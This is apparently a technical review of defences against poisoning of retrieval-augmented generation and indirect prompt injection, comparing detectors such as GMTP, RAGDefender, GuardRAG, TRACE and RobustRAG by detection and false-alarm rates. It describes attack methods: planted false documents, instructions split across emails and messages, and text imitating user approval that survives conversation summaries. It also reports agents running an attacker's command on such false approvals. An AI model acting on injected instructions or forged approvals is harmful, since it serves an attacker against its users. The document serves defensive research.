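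Kim and colleagues tested GMTP on three data sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that require several passages) and MS MARCO (web searches). They measured retrieval quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the ten results. With Contriever, the results for PoisonedRAG were:

| Data set | Plants removed | nDCG@10, no attack, without → with GMTP | nDCG@10, under attack, without → with GMTP |
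|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99.0% | 0.488 → 0.452 | 0.196 → 0.445 |
| HotpotQA | 98.7% | 0.604 → 0.519 | 0.237 → 0.508 |
| MS MARCO | 99.4% | 0.515 → 0.386 | 0.220 → 0.382 |

On Natural Questions, GMTP cut the attack success rate from 84.5% to 4.5%. Across both retrievers and three attacks, including Adversarial Decoding, it removed 96.7–100% of poisoned documents. Natural wording got poisoned documents past the perplexity filter but not past GMTP, probably because even those documents contained a few improbable words that raised their similarity to the query. GMTP also took about 20% less time than the perplexity filter. However, it needs the retriever's gradients, which a hosted embedding service doesn't normally provide.

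Kim and colleagues also report a "precision" of 79% to 100%, but this is the share of selected tokens that the attacker had inserted, not the share of removed documents that were planted. The false-positive rate among legitimate documents was 2.3% to 5.1%. If one retrieved document in 1,000 were planted, only about 2% of removed documents would be planted ones at a 5% false-positive rate.

These false alarms make retrieval worse, but the task can continue because another document replaces the one removed. With no attack, GMTP reduced retrieval quality by 7% on Natural Questions and 25% on MS MARCO. The drop on MS MARCO is larger than the false-positive rate alone would explain, probably because few documents answer any given question and GMTP removed some of those. Raising λ catches more poisoned documents but also removes more relevant ones.

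### RAGMask and RAGPart

RAGMask also hides parts of a document, but it measures how this changes the document's similarity to the question. It fetches more documents than the application needs and hides a few tokens at a time in each. If hiding a piece lowers the similarity by more than a threshold, RAGMask discards that piece. It then ranks the documents by what is left, so a poisoned document that ranked highly because of a few added words should no longer be selected. A legitimate document can also lose its most relevant phrase this way, so the threshold has to be high enough to limit such losses.

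RAGPart splits every document in the collection into N fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings for every combination of k fragments (k here is not the number of retrieved documents). It runs a search with each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. Averaging dilutes the effect of a fragment that contains the attacker's words.

Five fragments can be combined in threes in ten ways. Suppose two fragments are poisoned. If the retriever joined the fragments' text before embedding it, nine combinations would contain poisoned text. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging makes a combination harmless if only one of its fragments is poisoned. Under that assumption, only the three combinations containing both poisoned fragments can be harmful, and the other seven form a majority. With three poisoned fragments, seven combinations contain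 at least two, so the majority is no longer safe.

RAGPart and RAGMask were tested on Natural Questions and FiQA, a set of financial questions, using 512 questions, three planted documents per question and four retrievers. Both defences reduced the success of all four attacks. RAGPart did so slightly more, while RAGMask was slightly better at keeping relevant documents. An attack counted as successful if at least one planted document was retrieved, whether or not it changed an answer. The planted documents were irrelevant documents with wording added to make them rank highly, which suits defences that look for such wording.

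RAGPart does most of its extra work when the application loads its documents, although in the example above it also has to search ten sets of embeddings instead of one. RAGMask does its work after each question. If it checks 20 documents in 50 pieces each, it runs the retriever 1,000 extra times per question. Pathmanathan and colleagues compare the two methods by number of arithmetic operations, not running time, and recommend RAGPart where computing power is limited.

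### RAGDefender

In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) found that passages planted for the same MS MARCO question had an average similarity of 0.976 to each other, compared with 0.309 for clean passages. Their detector, RAGDefender, uses this difference. It first estimates how many retrieved passages were planted, then removes that many.

For questions that a single passage can answer, the method sorts the passages into two groups by similarity. It then finds the five most distinctive words in the retrieved set and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. The estimate, n, is the size of the smaller group if no more than half of the passages do, and the size of the larger group otherwise. For questions that need several passages, n is the number of passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the overall values.

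RAGDefender then finds the n(n − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if n is 1. It scores each passage by adding up the squared similarities of the pairs that include it, then removes the n passages with the highest scores. For single-passage questions, n is never zero, so RAGDefender removes at least one passage even when nobody has attacked the collection.

Kim, Lee and Koo tested RAGDefender on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with one to six planted passages per honest one. With 20 planted and five honest passages on Natural Questions, it cut the attack success rate against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. It took an average of 0.77 seconds per question and ran without a graphics processor. In BlendedRAG, another RAG design, it only cut the average success rate from 90% to 62% with six planted passages per honest one.

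RAGDefender detected 94% of the 20 planted passages, or about 19, but on average it estimated that there were 21.4. If it removed that many, two or three of them were among the five honest passages. The model could still answer correctly as long as the passage containing the answer remained. With no attack, RAGDefender kept that passage for 97% of questions, and accuracy fell by 2% with Gemini and not at all with the other models. However, in each single-answer test, one honest passage answered the question and the others were only loosely related, so the honest passages were unlikely to resemble each other. The task would be harder at a company with three pages about the same policy.

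### GuardRAG

GuardRAG protects honest passages by leaving small groups alone. It fetches ten documents where the application would normally use five, and drops the lower-ranked of any two with a similarity of at least 0.98. It then finds each remaining document's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and looks for the largest gap between consecutive values. The middle of the gap becomes the threshold for grouping documents, unless it is above 0.702, in which case GuardRAG groups nothing. Each group of three or more gets a score:

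score = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) / average distance from the group's centre

GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score. In one of Jiao and colleagues' examples, five planted documents had nearest-neighbour distances between 0.32 and 0.36, while the distances for the other documents started at 0.61. The threshold was 0.49, and GuardRAG removed exactly the five planted documents.

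GuardRAG was tested on 100 questions from each of the same three data sets, with five poisoned documents planted per question. It removed 87% to 100% of the poisoned documents and at most 10% of the legitimate ones. With PoisonedRAG's ready-made poisoned documents, it cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o to between 0% and 8%. It took 7.7 seconds per question on two graphics processors, probably including the time to write the answer.

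GuardRAG removed more honest documents when there was no attack. On HotpotQA, it removed 3% of them under attack and 11.4% on clean results. This is probably because it removes the most tightly grouped documents, which are the planted ones during an attack and honest ones otherwise. Most questions in a real application involve no attack, so the higher figure is the better guide. About a third of the honest documents lost were near-duplicates, which the application can usually spare. When Jiao and colleagues added honest paraphrases of correct passages, the loss rose to 35.6%, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%.

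In another of their examples, the question was which county the town of Macungie is in. Five planted passages named the wrong county and four honest ones supported the right one. All nine were so similar that GuardRAG grouped them together and removed them, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The model still answered correctly, presumably from what it had learned in training, but it couldn't do that for a question about a company's bank account.

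Jiao and colleagues also tested attacks designed to break up the group of planted documents. When they split the five planted documents into a set of three and a set of two, attacks succeeded 6% of the time, the same as without the split, and GuardRAG removed 99% of the planted documents. GuardRAG removes only one group per question, so if the split had worked, at least two of the five would have remained. The documents must still have been close enough to form one group, which makes this a weak test. A stronger attacker, who used feedback from GuardRAG to choose which documents to plant, succeeded 23% of the time.

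### Five passages about hotel deposits

Suppose an employee asks which account hotel deposits should go to, and the application retrieves five passages from the travel policy collection. The similarities below are invented.

| Passage | Content | Most similar passage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plant with the attacker's account number | B (0.97) |
| B | Plant, almost identical to A | A (0.97) |
| C | Policy page with the correct account number | D (0.65) |
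| D | Rules for cancelling a hotel | C (0.65) |
| E | Meal allowances | C (0.62) |

C, D and E are more similar to each other than to the plants, so RAGDefender puts A and B in the smaller group. If only A and B contain three of the five distinctive words, it estimates that there are two plants. It then uses only the most similar pair, A and B. Each of them scores 0.97² = 0.94, and the other passages score zero. RAGDefender removes both plants, and the model reads the correct account number. But if C also contains three of the words, as a page on the same subject easily could, the estimate rises to three and RAGDefender removes C too.

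Now suppose that A and B are genuine. The finance team changed the account last month and announced it in two similar notices, and C still gives the old number. If the similarities and distinctive words are the same as in the attack, RAGDefender's calculation gives the same result, so it removes both notices and leaves the outdated page.

GuardRAG would keep A and B whether they are honest notices or planted documents, assuming the five extra documents it fetches are unrelated. The similarity between A and B is just below 0.98, so GuardRAG doesn't treat them as duplicates, and a group of two is too small for it to remove. With a third notice or a third planted document, GuardRAG could remove the whole group.

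If A is the only planted document and another handbook page takes B's place, A may form a group by itself. RAGDefender then estimates that there is one planted document and looks for the most similar pair, which is now C and D. C and D tie for removal, and A stays. In one of Kim, Lee and Koo's tests on HotpotQA, a single planted document still succeeded for 20% of questions despite RAGDefender.

### Plants with ordinary wording

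GMTP can detect a lone plant, but it relies on the plant containing improbable words that raise the similarity. When Kim and colleagues reduced the number of optimised tokens in each PoisonedRAG plant from 30 to one, the number of plants reaching the top ten on Natural Questions with DPR fell from 773 to 282 out of 1,000. But GMTP caught only 50% of those, compared with nearly all of the originals. Kim and colleagues didn't test false documents with no optimised tokens, but they expect GMTP to struggle with them.

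RAGPart and RAGMask have the same weakness. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that a defence at the retrieval stage cannot catch a document that is on topic but false. Their example is a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. It is about as similar to a question about Everest's location as the true document is, because retrievers measure what a text is about, not whether it is true.

An attacker who relies on plain wording has less control over retrieval, but this matters less in a small collection. A document planted in Natural Questions competes with 2.7 million documents. A planted page about hotel deposits in a company's travel policy may compete with only two or three on the same subject, so it can reach the top five without added words.

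## Finding poisoned documents by their effect on the answer

A planted document may be worded like any other, but it does harm only if it changes the model's answer. A detector can therefore compare the model's answers with and without a document, or measure how strongly the document's words push the model towards an answer. Legitimate documents also change answers, so an effect on the answer does not by itself show that a document is poisoned.

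### Leaving out one document at a time

Two defences share the name RAGuard. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, describe one that fetches extra documents and filters them by perplexity and by similarity to the question, so it is closer to the filters in the previous section. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, describe the other, which has two layers. The first is a retriever trained to rank false rewrites of a document below the original. The second is *leave-one-out decoding*, which tests each of the k documents that the retriever fetches:

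1. The model answers the question with all k documents, which gives a reference answer.
2. It answers k more times, each time without one of the documents.
3. For each document i, the detector computes sᵢ, the similarity between the reference answer and the answer without that document.
4. It also computes ΔHᵢ, the amount by which the model's uncertainty falls when the document is missing.
5. It removes the document with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold.

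The score is:

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

If leaving out a document gives an answer with a similarity of 0.3 to the reference and lowers the uncertainty by 0.4, the document scores 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. A document that makes no difference scores zero.

For ten documents, the model runs eleven times, once for the reference answer and ten times with a different document missing. If each document has 200 tokens, an ordinary answer requires reading 2,000 tokens of documents. The ten extra runs read 1,800 each, which brings the total to 20,000. The final answer needs no twelfth run, because one of the ten runs has already produced the answer without the removed document. The ten runs don't depend on each other, so a team with its own hardware can run them together and wait about as long as for two answers, though a customer of a hosted model still pays for all eleven runs.

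Kumar and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and five documents per question. No attack succeeded with leave-one-out decoding, but few had succeeded without it. With 10% of the data poisoned, 69 questions had a planted document among the candidates, and attacks on the ordinary retriever succeeded for seven of them. With 30% poisoned, they succeeded for ten of 190. By the rule of three, zero successes in 69 and 190 questions are compatible with true success rates of up to 4.3% and 1.6%. PoisonedRAG succeeded much more often in the previous section's tests, so these attacks were weak.

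Kumar and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate or answer accuracy on clean questions, but they do report how often the correct document was among the five. In the worst case, this fell from 31.8% of questions to 27.4% with leave-one-out decoding on, so the detector removed about one in seven of the correct documents the retriever had found. They also trained classifiers on eight signals per document, including the change in the answer. The better classifier caught 79% of planted documents but flagged 42% of legitimate ones, even though some of its signals used the correct answer, which a live detector wouldn't have. That experiment used a much smaller language model, so the rates may not carry over.

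Leave-one-out decoding fails when planted documents agree. If two documents give the same false account number, removing either one leaves the other, so the answer stays the same and both score close to zero. Kumar and colleagues propose repeating the test after each removal, but the first round still has to find one of the planted documents. Leaving out each pair of documents in turn would expose two planted documents, but would take 45 more runs for ten documents.

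### TRACE

TRACE, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for exactly this kind of agreement. It doesn't generate an answer. Instead, it measures how strongly each token in a document affects the probability that the model gives to a fixed phrase y, "Yes, the answer is:". For a token with embedding xᵢ in document x:

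influence(xᵢ) = ‖∂ log P(y | x) / ∂xᵢ‖

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question, and joins adjacent tokens into phrases. A phrase becomes a candidate if at least four of the retrieved documents contain it. The second check replaces the fixed phrase with the candidate and measures influence again. If a word from the candidate is among the three most influential tokens in at least three documents, TRACE raises an alarm. The candidate is often the attacker's answer, which helps an investigator begin.

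TRACE processes every document once in the first stage and once more for each candidate. Ten documents and three candidates take 40 passes, each of which processes a single document and computes gradients. With five documents, TRACE took just over a second per question for two models and about nine seconds for a third. It only works with models whose gradients the team can compute, which rules out most hosted models.

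With the thresholds above, the averages over three models and three data sets were:

| Documents retrieved | Plants among them | Attacks detected | Clean questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 13% |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 58% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% | 85% |
| 5 | 3 | 23% | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 13% |

TRACE's main result of 88% comes from a test in which every retrieved document was planted. When only one document was planted, TRACE raised an alarm less often than it did on clean questions, so its alarms were not evidence of an attack. Looser thresholds raised detection of single planted documents to 68% but also caused more false alarms. Retrieving more documents makes words more likely to recur by chance, so a team has to reset the thresholds whenever it changes the number of documents retrieved.

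Stricter thresholds cut the false-positive rate to 7.7% for five documents. In nearly half of the remaining false alarms, the phrase TRACE found was the correct answer, because honest documents also agree with each other. For 17 questions where at least three honest passages supported the right answer, the false-positive rate was 39%. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first filter before another check. TRACE doesn't change the answer, but an application that refused to answer after every alarm would leave 13% of clean questions unanswered.

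### RobustRAG

RobustRAG limits how much any one document can influence the answer, without trying to identify poisoned documents. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this approach *isolate-then-aggregate* in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The application splits the retrieved passages into groups and asks the model to answer from each group separately. It then extracts keywords from the replies and keeps those that appear in many of them. The model writes its final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again. Instead of extracting keywords, a second version combines the model's next-token probabilities from each group.

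Suppose there are ten passages, each in its own group, and the application keeps any keyword that appears in at least three replies. Five replies contain the right answer. An attacker who gets one passage into the top ten pushes out one legitimate passage, so at least four replies still contain the right answer. The planted passage affects only one reply, so it can add at most one to any keyword's count. A keyword that appears in two legitimate replies may or may not reach three, so the attacker could produce several different sets of kept keywords, but few enough to check. If the model's final answer is correct for every set, the question is certified.

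More formally, let r′ be the application's answer after an attack, a the reference answer and M a measure of quality. The certificate guarantees that:

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every attack that adds at most k′ passages

For questions with short answers, M is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a certified question has τ = 1. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% of clean questions correctly and had a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly and had no certified accuracy. Against PoisonedRAG and prompt injection, RobustRAG cut the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

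About half of the questions RobustRAG got right came with a guarantee. Computing the guarantee requires a reference answer, so a team can do it for test questions but not for a question a user has just asked. The guarantee also assumes a limit on the number of malicious passages, and Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one malicious passage in ten. They point out that no defence of this kind can work unless useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. A company with only one page about hotel deposits, for example, can't meet that condition.

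With ten groups, the keyword version also needs eleven calls, but each of the first ten includes only one passage. In the example with 200-token documents, those ten calls process about 2,000 tokens, a tenth of what leave-one-out decoding processes. RobustRAG doesn't flag documents, so it has no detection or false-positive rate, and the planted passage stays in the collection.

### A single false correction

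*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can plant only one document per question, which presents a falsehood as a recent correction. The tests used four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and no defences. The models gave the attacker's answer for 86% to 91% of 100 questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO. A single PoisonedRAG document succeeded for only 30% to 46% of the Natural Questions set. The rates were lower on MS MARCO mostly because the application retrieved a planted document for only 66% of those questions, so the models gave the attacker's answer nearly every time one was retrieved.

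The collections were small. The one for Natural Questions held about 120 genuine passages for 100 questions. A planted document therefore typically competed with one genuine passage on its subject, much as a planted page in a company's travel policy would.

Lu and colleagues leave defences to future work. The closest evidence is from Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, who planted one PoisonedRAG passage per question and retrieved five passages for Llama 3 8B. They tested KeywordAgg, an adaptation of RobustRAG's keyword version, and TrustRAG, which filters passages and then resolves conflicts between the rest. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim:

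| Data set | No defence | KeywordAgg | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35% | 38% | 11% |
| Natural Questions | 42% | 20% | 7% |

KeywordAgg halved the attack's success on Natural Questions but didn't help on HotpotQA, probably because HotpotQA's questions need facts from several passages and KeywordAgg separates them. The HotpotQA figure covers only the 79 questions with a clear verdict for both defences. When Dahal and Xiong searched the HotpotQA answers for the attacker's text, they found that KeywordAgg had removed it from 15 answers and introduced it into 15 others. Some of the latter 15 may have mentioned the false claim only to reject it, as was true of most such cases they checked by hand for TrustRAG.

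ToxicRAG's false corrections are more persuasive than PoisonedRAG's plain assertions, so both defences may do worse against them.

### True and false updates

Suppose the travel policy collection has one page with the account number for hotel deposits, and someone adds a notice that the account has changed. The model gives the new number when both documents are in its context and the old one when the notice is left out, so leave-one-out decoding gives the notice a high score and may remove it. Removing the notice saves the company money if an attacker wrote it, but if the finance team wrote it, an employee sends a deposit to a closed account.

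The attacker's notice and the finance team's could be identical. Removing either one would then change the model's answers in the same way, so no threshold on a score computed from those answers could separate them. Kumar and colleagues disagree, arguing that only removing a planted document makes the model more certain. However, removing a true correction can have the same effect, because it contradicts the old page just as much as a false one does. They have not yet published a test of how much the uncertainty term contributes.

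RobustRAG wouldn't settle the matter either, because each account number would get one vote and the application would keep both or neither. TRACE would find no repeated answer, so it would probably flag nothing.

TrustRAG can discard a lot of true information. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested it on NeoQA, a set of questions that models can rarely answer without retrieved documents. Even with no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer 37% of questions without documents, accuracy fell only from 49% to 44%. Tests on old, well-known facts may therefore miss most of the damage a defence does, because the model can fall back on what it learned in training. The same caution applies to TrustRAG's good results in Dahal and Xiong's test, which used HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

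To tell the two notices apart, the application needs to know where they came from. It could check which employee uploaded the notice, or look up the account number in the finance system. The evidence has to come from records the attacker can't write to. A date or signature inside the document is part of the attacker's text. Xiang and colleagues also treat timestamps and search rankings as unreliable because attackers can manipulate them. An upload log is better evidence, though an attacker with a stolen employee password will still look legitimate.

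Lu and colleagues call for tests of provenance checks but don't run any, so a team would have to measure how well its own checks work. The application can use each document's influence on the answer to help decide when to run them. If a single document determines the answer to a question about a payment, the application can ask for confirmation of that document's source before it shows the answer. It can skip the check when removing any one document doesn't change the answer, although several planted documents that support the same answer would then get through.

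### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Measuring a document's influence on the answer is much more useful after a user reports that the answer is wrong. The answer is already known to be false, so the remaining task is to find which document caused the error.

RAGForensics, described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), starts from the question and the wrong answer. It retrieves the most relevant documents and uses a language model to identify which ones caused that answer. It removes those and retrieves again, because removing one poisoned document can bring another into the top results. It stops when it finds no more poisoned documents among the top results. RAGOrigin, from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), narrows down the documents that could be responsible, then combines several measures to identify the poisoned ones.

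Chen and colleagues reran RAGForensics with three models on three data sets. Its detection rate was between 85% and 99%, and it took 5 to 17 seconds per question. TRACE did as well or better in all nine combinations of model and data set, without being given the wrong answer. But Chen and colleagues developed TRACE, and they used looser thresholds than those in the table above. They also give no false-positive rate for RAGForensics, which an investigator needs to know before deleting the documents it flags.

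A team can also use leave-one-out decoding to investigate answers that users report as wrong. Checking twenty reported answers a day, with ten documents each, would take only 220 runs. The application has to save the question, the retrieved documents and the answer, because the collection may have changed by the time someone complains. If removing single documents doesn't correct the answer, the investigator can remove all the documents that support it at once.

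Removing a document may correct the answer even when that document is genuine. Dahal and Xiong built attacks in which the false answer appears only when the model combines a planted passage with a genuine one. Removing either passage corrects the answer, so the investigator still has to check which is false.

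## Attacks that use the length and structure of the context

In Dahal and Xiong's attack, the model gives the false answer only when it combines two passages. Most detectors score each passage separately and flag the input if any score is above a threshold, so they miss attacks in which no single passage looks suspicious. But the model reads all the passages at once, along with the markers between them, so an attack can depend on how long the context is, how its parts fit together, or who seems to be speaking.

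### Text past the detector's limit

Of the fifteen detectors Liu compared, ten read 512 tokens at a time, one reads 1,024 and four read 2,048. Eleven of the fifteen discard everything past their limit. The two language models Liu used as judges received only the first 6,000 characters of each tool output, or roughly 1,500 tokens. An agent's own model can read far more. In *Compaction Laundering*, a study of coding agents, Dabirsiaghi (2026) gave one model about 908,000 tokens. A detector that reads only the first 512 would cover less than 0.06% of that. Liu's results don't show how many missed attacks were past the cutoff.

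The other four detectors, Sheltron and three versions of Prompt Guard, split long text into windows and take the highest score. This covers the whole text but raises more false alarms. The formula for tasks with several outputs also applies to windows. If errors are independent and each window has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless 40-window document raises an alarm 1 − 0.999^40 = 3.9% of the time. Forty windows of 512 tokens hold about 16,000 words. The 908,000-token context would need 1,774 windows and raise a false alarm 83% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, because a page full of code or tables produces many similar windows, so the true rate for 40 windows could be anywhere from 0.1% to 4%.

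The invented assistant from the section on false alarms can tolerate a rate of 0.05% per output. For a 40-window output, that leaves about 0.00125% per window, and the team would need about 240,000 harmless windows without an alarm to show that the detector meets that rate. Calibrating on whole documents is easier. The team records the highest score in each harmless document, groups the documents by length and sets a threshold for each group. Long documents will usually get a higher threshold, so the detector may miss an attack in a long report that it would catch in a short email. An attacker who controls a web page could exploit this by making the page longer.

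Sheltron uses 1,024-token windows that start every 768 tokens. Neighbouring windows share 256 tokens, so any passage of up to 256 tokens appears whole in at least one window. A long document needs about a third more windows than it would without the overlap. With 512-token windows, starting one every 256 tokens instead of every 512 would increase the number of windows from 40 to 79 and, if errors were independent, raise the false-alarm rate from 3.9% to 7.6%. The real increase would be smaller, because errors will often coincide in windows that share half their text. Liu didn't test Sheltron without the overlap, and no published detection rate shows how many extra attacks overlapping windows catch.

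### Instructions in pieces

Overlapping windows work only if the attack fits inside one of them. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of indirect prompt injection, distinguishes a single planted text that directs many steps from an attack spread over several planted texts, which the agent combines while doing the user's task. A detector can catch the single text by reading one passage, but it may have to link text from different sources and keep track of earlier interactions to catch the spread-out attack.

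Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, measured how often such attacks succeed. They split instructions into incomplete pieces, hid the pieces in long emails, GitHub content and Slack messages, and used an automated search to revise each attack based on the target agent's responses. Across seven models, the attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time on average, ranging from 8.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 91.4% for Gemma-4-31B. Attacks that used the same search but kept the instruction whole succeeded 32.8% of the time on average. When the pieces were in separate tool outputs, average success was 40.7% or 47.6%, depending on how much other text surrounded them.

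These attackers had a big advantage, because each search could run the target agent up to 129 times. An earlier split attack without such a search succeeded only 5.1% of the time. In a test on four models, split instructions never worked without added text around them, but succeeded 75.3% of the time with 8,000 tokens of it. Shortening tool outputs before the agent reads them might therefore help, but the cuts would have to be severe, because average success across the seven models was still 54.1% with 2,000 added tokens.

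Lee and colleagues didn't test any detectors on these attacks, and nobody has published a detection or false-alarm rate for split injections. One of their experiments suggests that catching either piece would stop most of these attacks. When they removed one piece from attacks that had worked, at most 29.3% still succeeded for any combination of model and application, and often none did. But each piece contains only part of an instruction, so a classifier trained on complete attacks may give it a low score. The attack also needs text that prompts the agent to combine the pieces, and that text may be easier to recognise as a command.

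### Scoring the whole session

An application can keep the score of every turn and combine them. Averaging is the obvious method, but an average can never exceed the highest single score. If every turn in a conversation scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after four turns or forty, and a threshold of 0.7 never flags it. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proposes a formula that adds to the highest score instead:

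score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns that match a pattern + bonuses

The patterns are lists of suspicious phrases. The bonuses apply when a conversation matches several kinds of phrase, its scores keep rising or the user repeats similar messages. Four turns that each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase now total 0.95, so the detector flags the conversation. A four-turn conversation in which a single turn scores 0.3 totals only 0.41.

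The formula flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of them real ChatGPT sessions. Corll's detection rate doesn't show how well the formula detects prompt injection, because the attack conversations came mostly from jailbreak prompts. Corll found no public collection of multi-turn injections to test on, and there is no published detection rate for them. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) also proposes scoring the session as a whole, but to detect conversations that gradually become unsafe.

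Adding up scores across turns detects a user who keeps trying better than it detects an injection split into pieces. The formula counts the share of turns that match a pattern, so two suspicious tool outputs in a 40-turn session raise the total by only 0.02. If no piece of the injection matches a pattern, the total is zero.

A detector that reads the pieces together doesn't have this problem. An LLM judge could reread the whole session after each tool output, but for a task with ten outputs of 1,000 tokens, it would read 55,000 tokens of tool output instead of 10,000. At 20,000 tasks a day, the invented assistant's judge would read 1.1 billion tokens a day instead of 200 million. Reading the session only once, just before the agent does something hard to undo, brings the total back to 200 million. The judge could still miss pieces that are far apart. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon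 LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that language models struggle to attend to long histories in which little of the text matters. No published rates show how well a whole-session judge detects split injections.

Another approach is to check whether the agent has drifted from the user's task. TaskTracker compares the model's activations before and after it reads a text, and LlamaFirewall checks the agent's reasoning for a changed goal. Jia and colleagues measured TaskTracker's error rates on complete instructions, but its rates for split attacks are unpublished. Each piece of a split attack might shift the activations too little to reach the threshold. Comparing the latest activations with those at the start of the session would capture the combined shift, but it would also capture harmless changes as the conversation moves on.

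Any session-level detector can also learn the position and length shortcuts that Kale and Vishwanath found in probes. A fair test therefore needs two copies of each attacked session, one with the attack removed and one with the attack replaced by harmless text of similar length.

### Text that imitates another role

An attacker can also make text in a tool output look like a message from the user or developer, or like the model's own reasoning. In Ye and colleagues' agent test, injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against most models. Adding text that imitated the model's reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

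Role markers also lose influence with distance. Ye and colleagues measured how strongly a model's activations identified text as part of the system prompt. This identification weakened steadily towards the end of the prompt, and repeating the system marker made no difference. A long set of developer instructions can therefore lose some of its authority even without an attack.

Ordinary code can search each tool output for strings that match the application's own role markers and *escape* them, or rewrite them so that the software treats them as plain characters. This requires no threshold, and a false match does little harm because the text stays readable. But it doesn't catch text that copies another role's style without its markers.

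A probe could catch imitated style by comparing the role that the marker gives with the role that the model's activations suggest. Ye and colleagues leave this as an open question and report no detection or false-alarm rate. Their data suggests that false alarms would be a problem, because the text that their probes attributed to the user despite its tool marker came from real conversations with chatbots, not from injections. People often write emails and chat messages in the same style, so a detector based on this mismatch could flag much of an ordinary inbox.

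### Conversation summaries

When a conversation nears the model's length limit, many agents have a model summarise it, then continue from the summary alone. Developers call this *compaction*. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes compaction as starting at a set fraction of the limit. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and a fraction of 0.8, it starts at 160,000 tokens. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents use such summaries.

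A summary can leave out a rule that the user set. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. A summary can also attribute a stranger's words to the user, an error that Dabirsiaghi studied in nine open-source coding agents.

Five of the agents convert the conversation to plain text for the summariser, with a written label before each message. When a file or web page imitated a user message, their summaries recorded a false approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of trials. The other four agents keep each message's role in a separate field, which text inside a message can't change, and their summaries never made this error in 15 trials per agent. These are small samples, and Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, a security vendor. One of the five agents,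 pi, made the error in every trial here but in only 67% to 69% of a larger set of trials in the same paper. Still, the way the agents record roles explains the large difference between the two groups.

Further summaries didn't remove the error. With pi, the share of summaries with a false attribution stayed at 67% through five rounds of compaction. Agents also acted on the false approval. After a session of about 26,000 tokens, the agent ran the attacker's command in all five trials. After about 263,000 tokens, it did so in two of five, the same rate as when the user had really given permission. In live sessions with pi, the attack worked in three of six attempts, and the agent never ran the command after compaction in the five clean sessions.

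An injection classifier is poorly suited to screening these summaries, because a false statement that the user approved something looks the same as a true one. Telling the summariser to ignore instructions in the conversation stopped only about 13% of false attributions with Claude and 25% with GPT.

Dabirsiaghi had more success by checking each summary against the user's real messages, which the application still holds. A program compares every claim the summary attributes to the user with both the untrusted text and the user's messages. If the claim resembles untrusted text more closely than anything the user wrote, by more than a threshold, the program keeps the claim but marks its source as unknown.

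| Threshold | Legitimate claims relabelled | False attributions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 82% |
| 0.10 | 6% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 2% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 70% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 56% |

The middle column comes from 324 claims in clean summaries. Dabirsiaghi recommends 0.15, but even with a 2% error rate, the check will relabel at least one legitimate claim in a third of summaries that contain 20 of them, if the errors are independent. Relabelling a permission may only make the agent ask again, but relabelling a prohibition is worse because the agent may then ignore it. A simpler check that required an exact match with the user's words caught nearly every false attribution, but it relabelled 72% to 100% of legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase.

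Dabirsiaghi also quotes a detection rate of at most 67% for published classifiers. That figure comes from another paper's data and has no accompanying false-positive rate, so it can't be used for a direct comparison.

Preventing the error is better than catching 77% of cases. Developers can keep roles in separate fields or escape any imitation labels before joining the messages. When Dabirsiaghi planted the same text without an imitation label, the rate of false attribution in pi's summaries fell from 87% to 6%, so escaping the labels should remove most of the problem. Neither fix restores a rule that the summary dropped, but the application can copy the user's rules word for word into each new context.

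A team that uses the check should run it from the first compaction onwards, while the application still has the original tool output. Once the application discards that output, a detector has only the summary to show who said what. The same problem applies to notes that an assistant saves for future sessions.

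## Screening, checking and auditing an assistant's memory

An attacker can plant a false memory in one session and cause harm weeks later, when the document that carried it is no longer in the context.

### Writing, retrieval and use

A memory attack has to pass through three stages. At *writing*, the assistant reads the attacker's text and saves a false memory. At *retrieval*, the application puts that memory into the context of a later session. At *use*, the model acts on it. The overall success rate is the product of the rates for the three stages:

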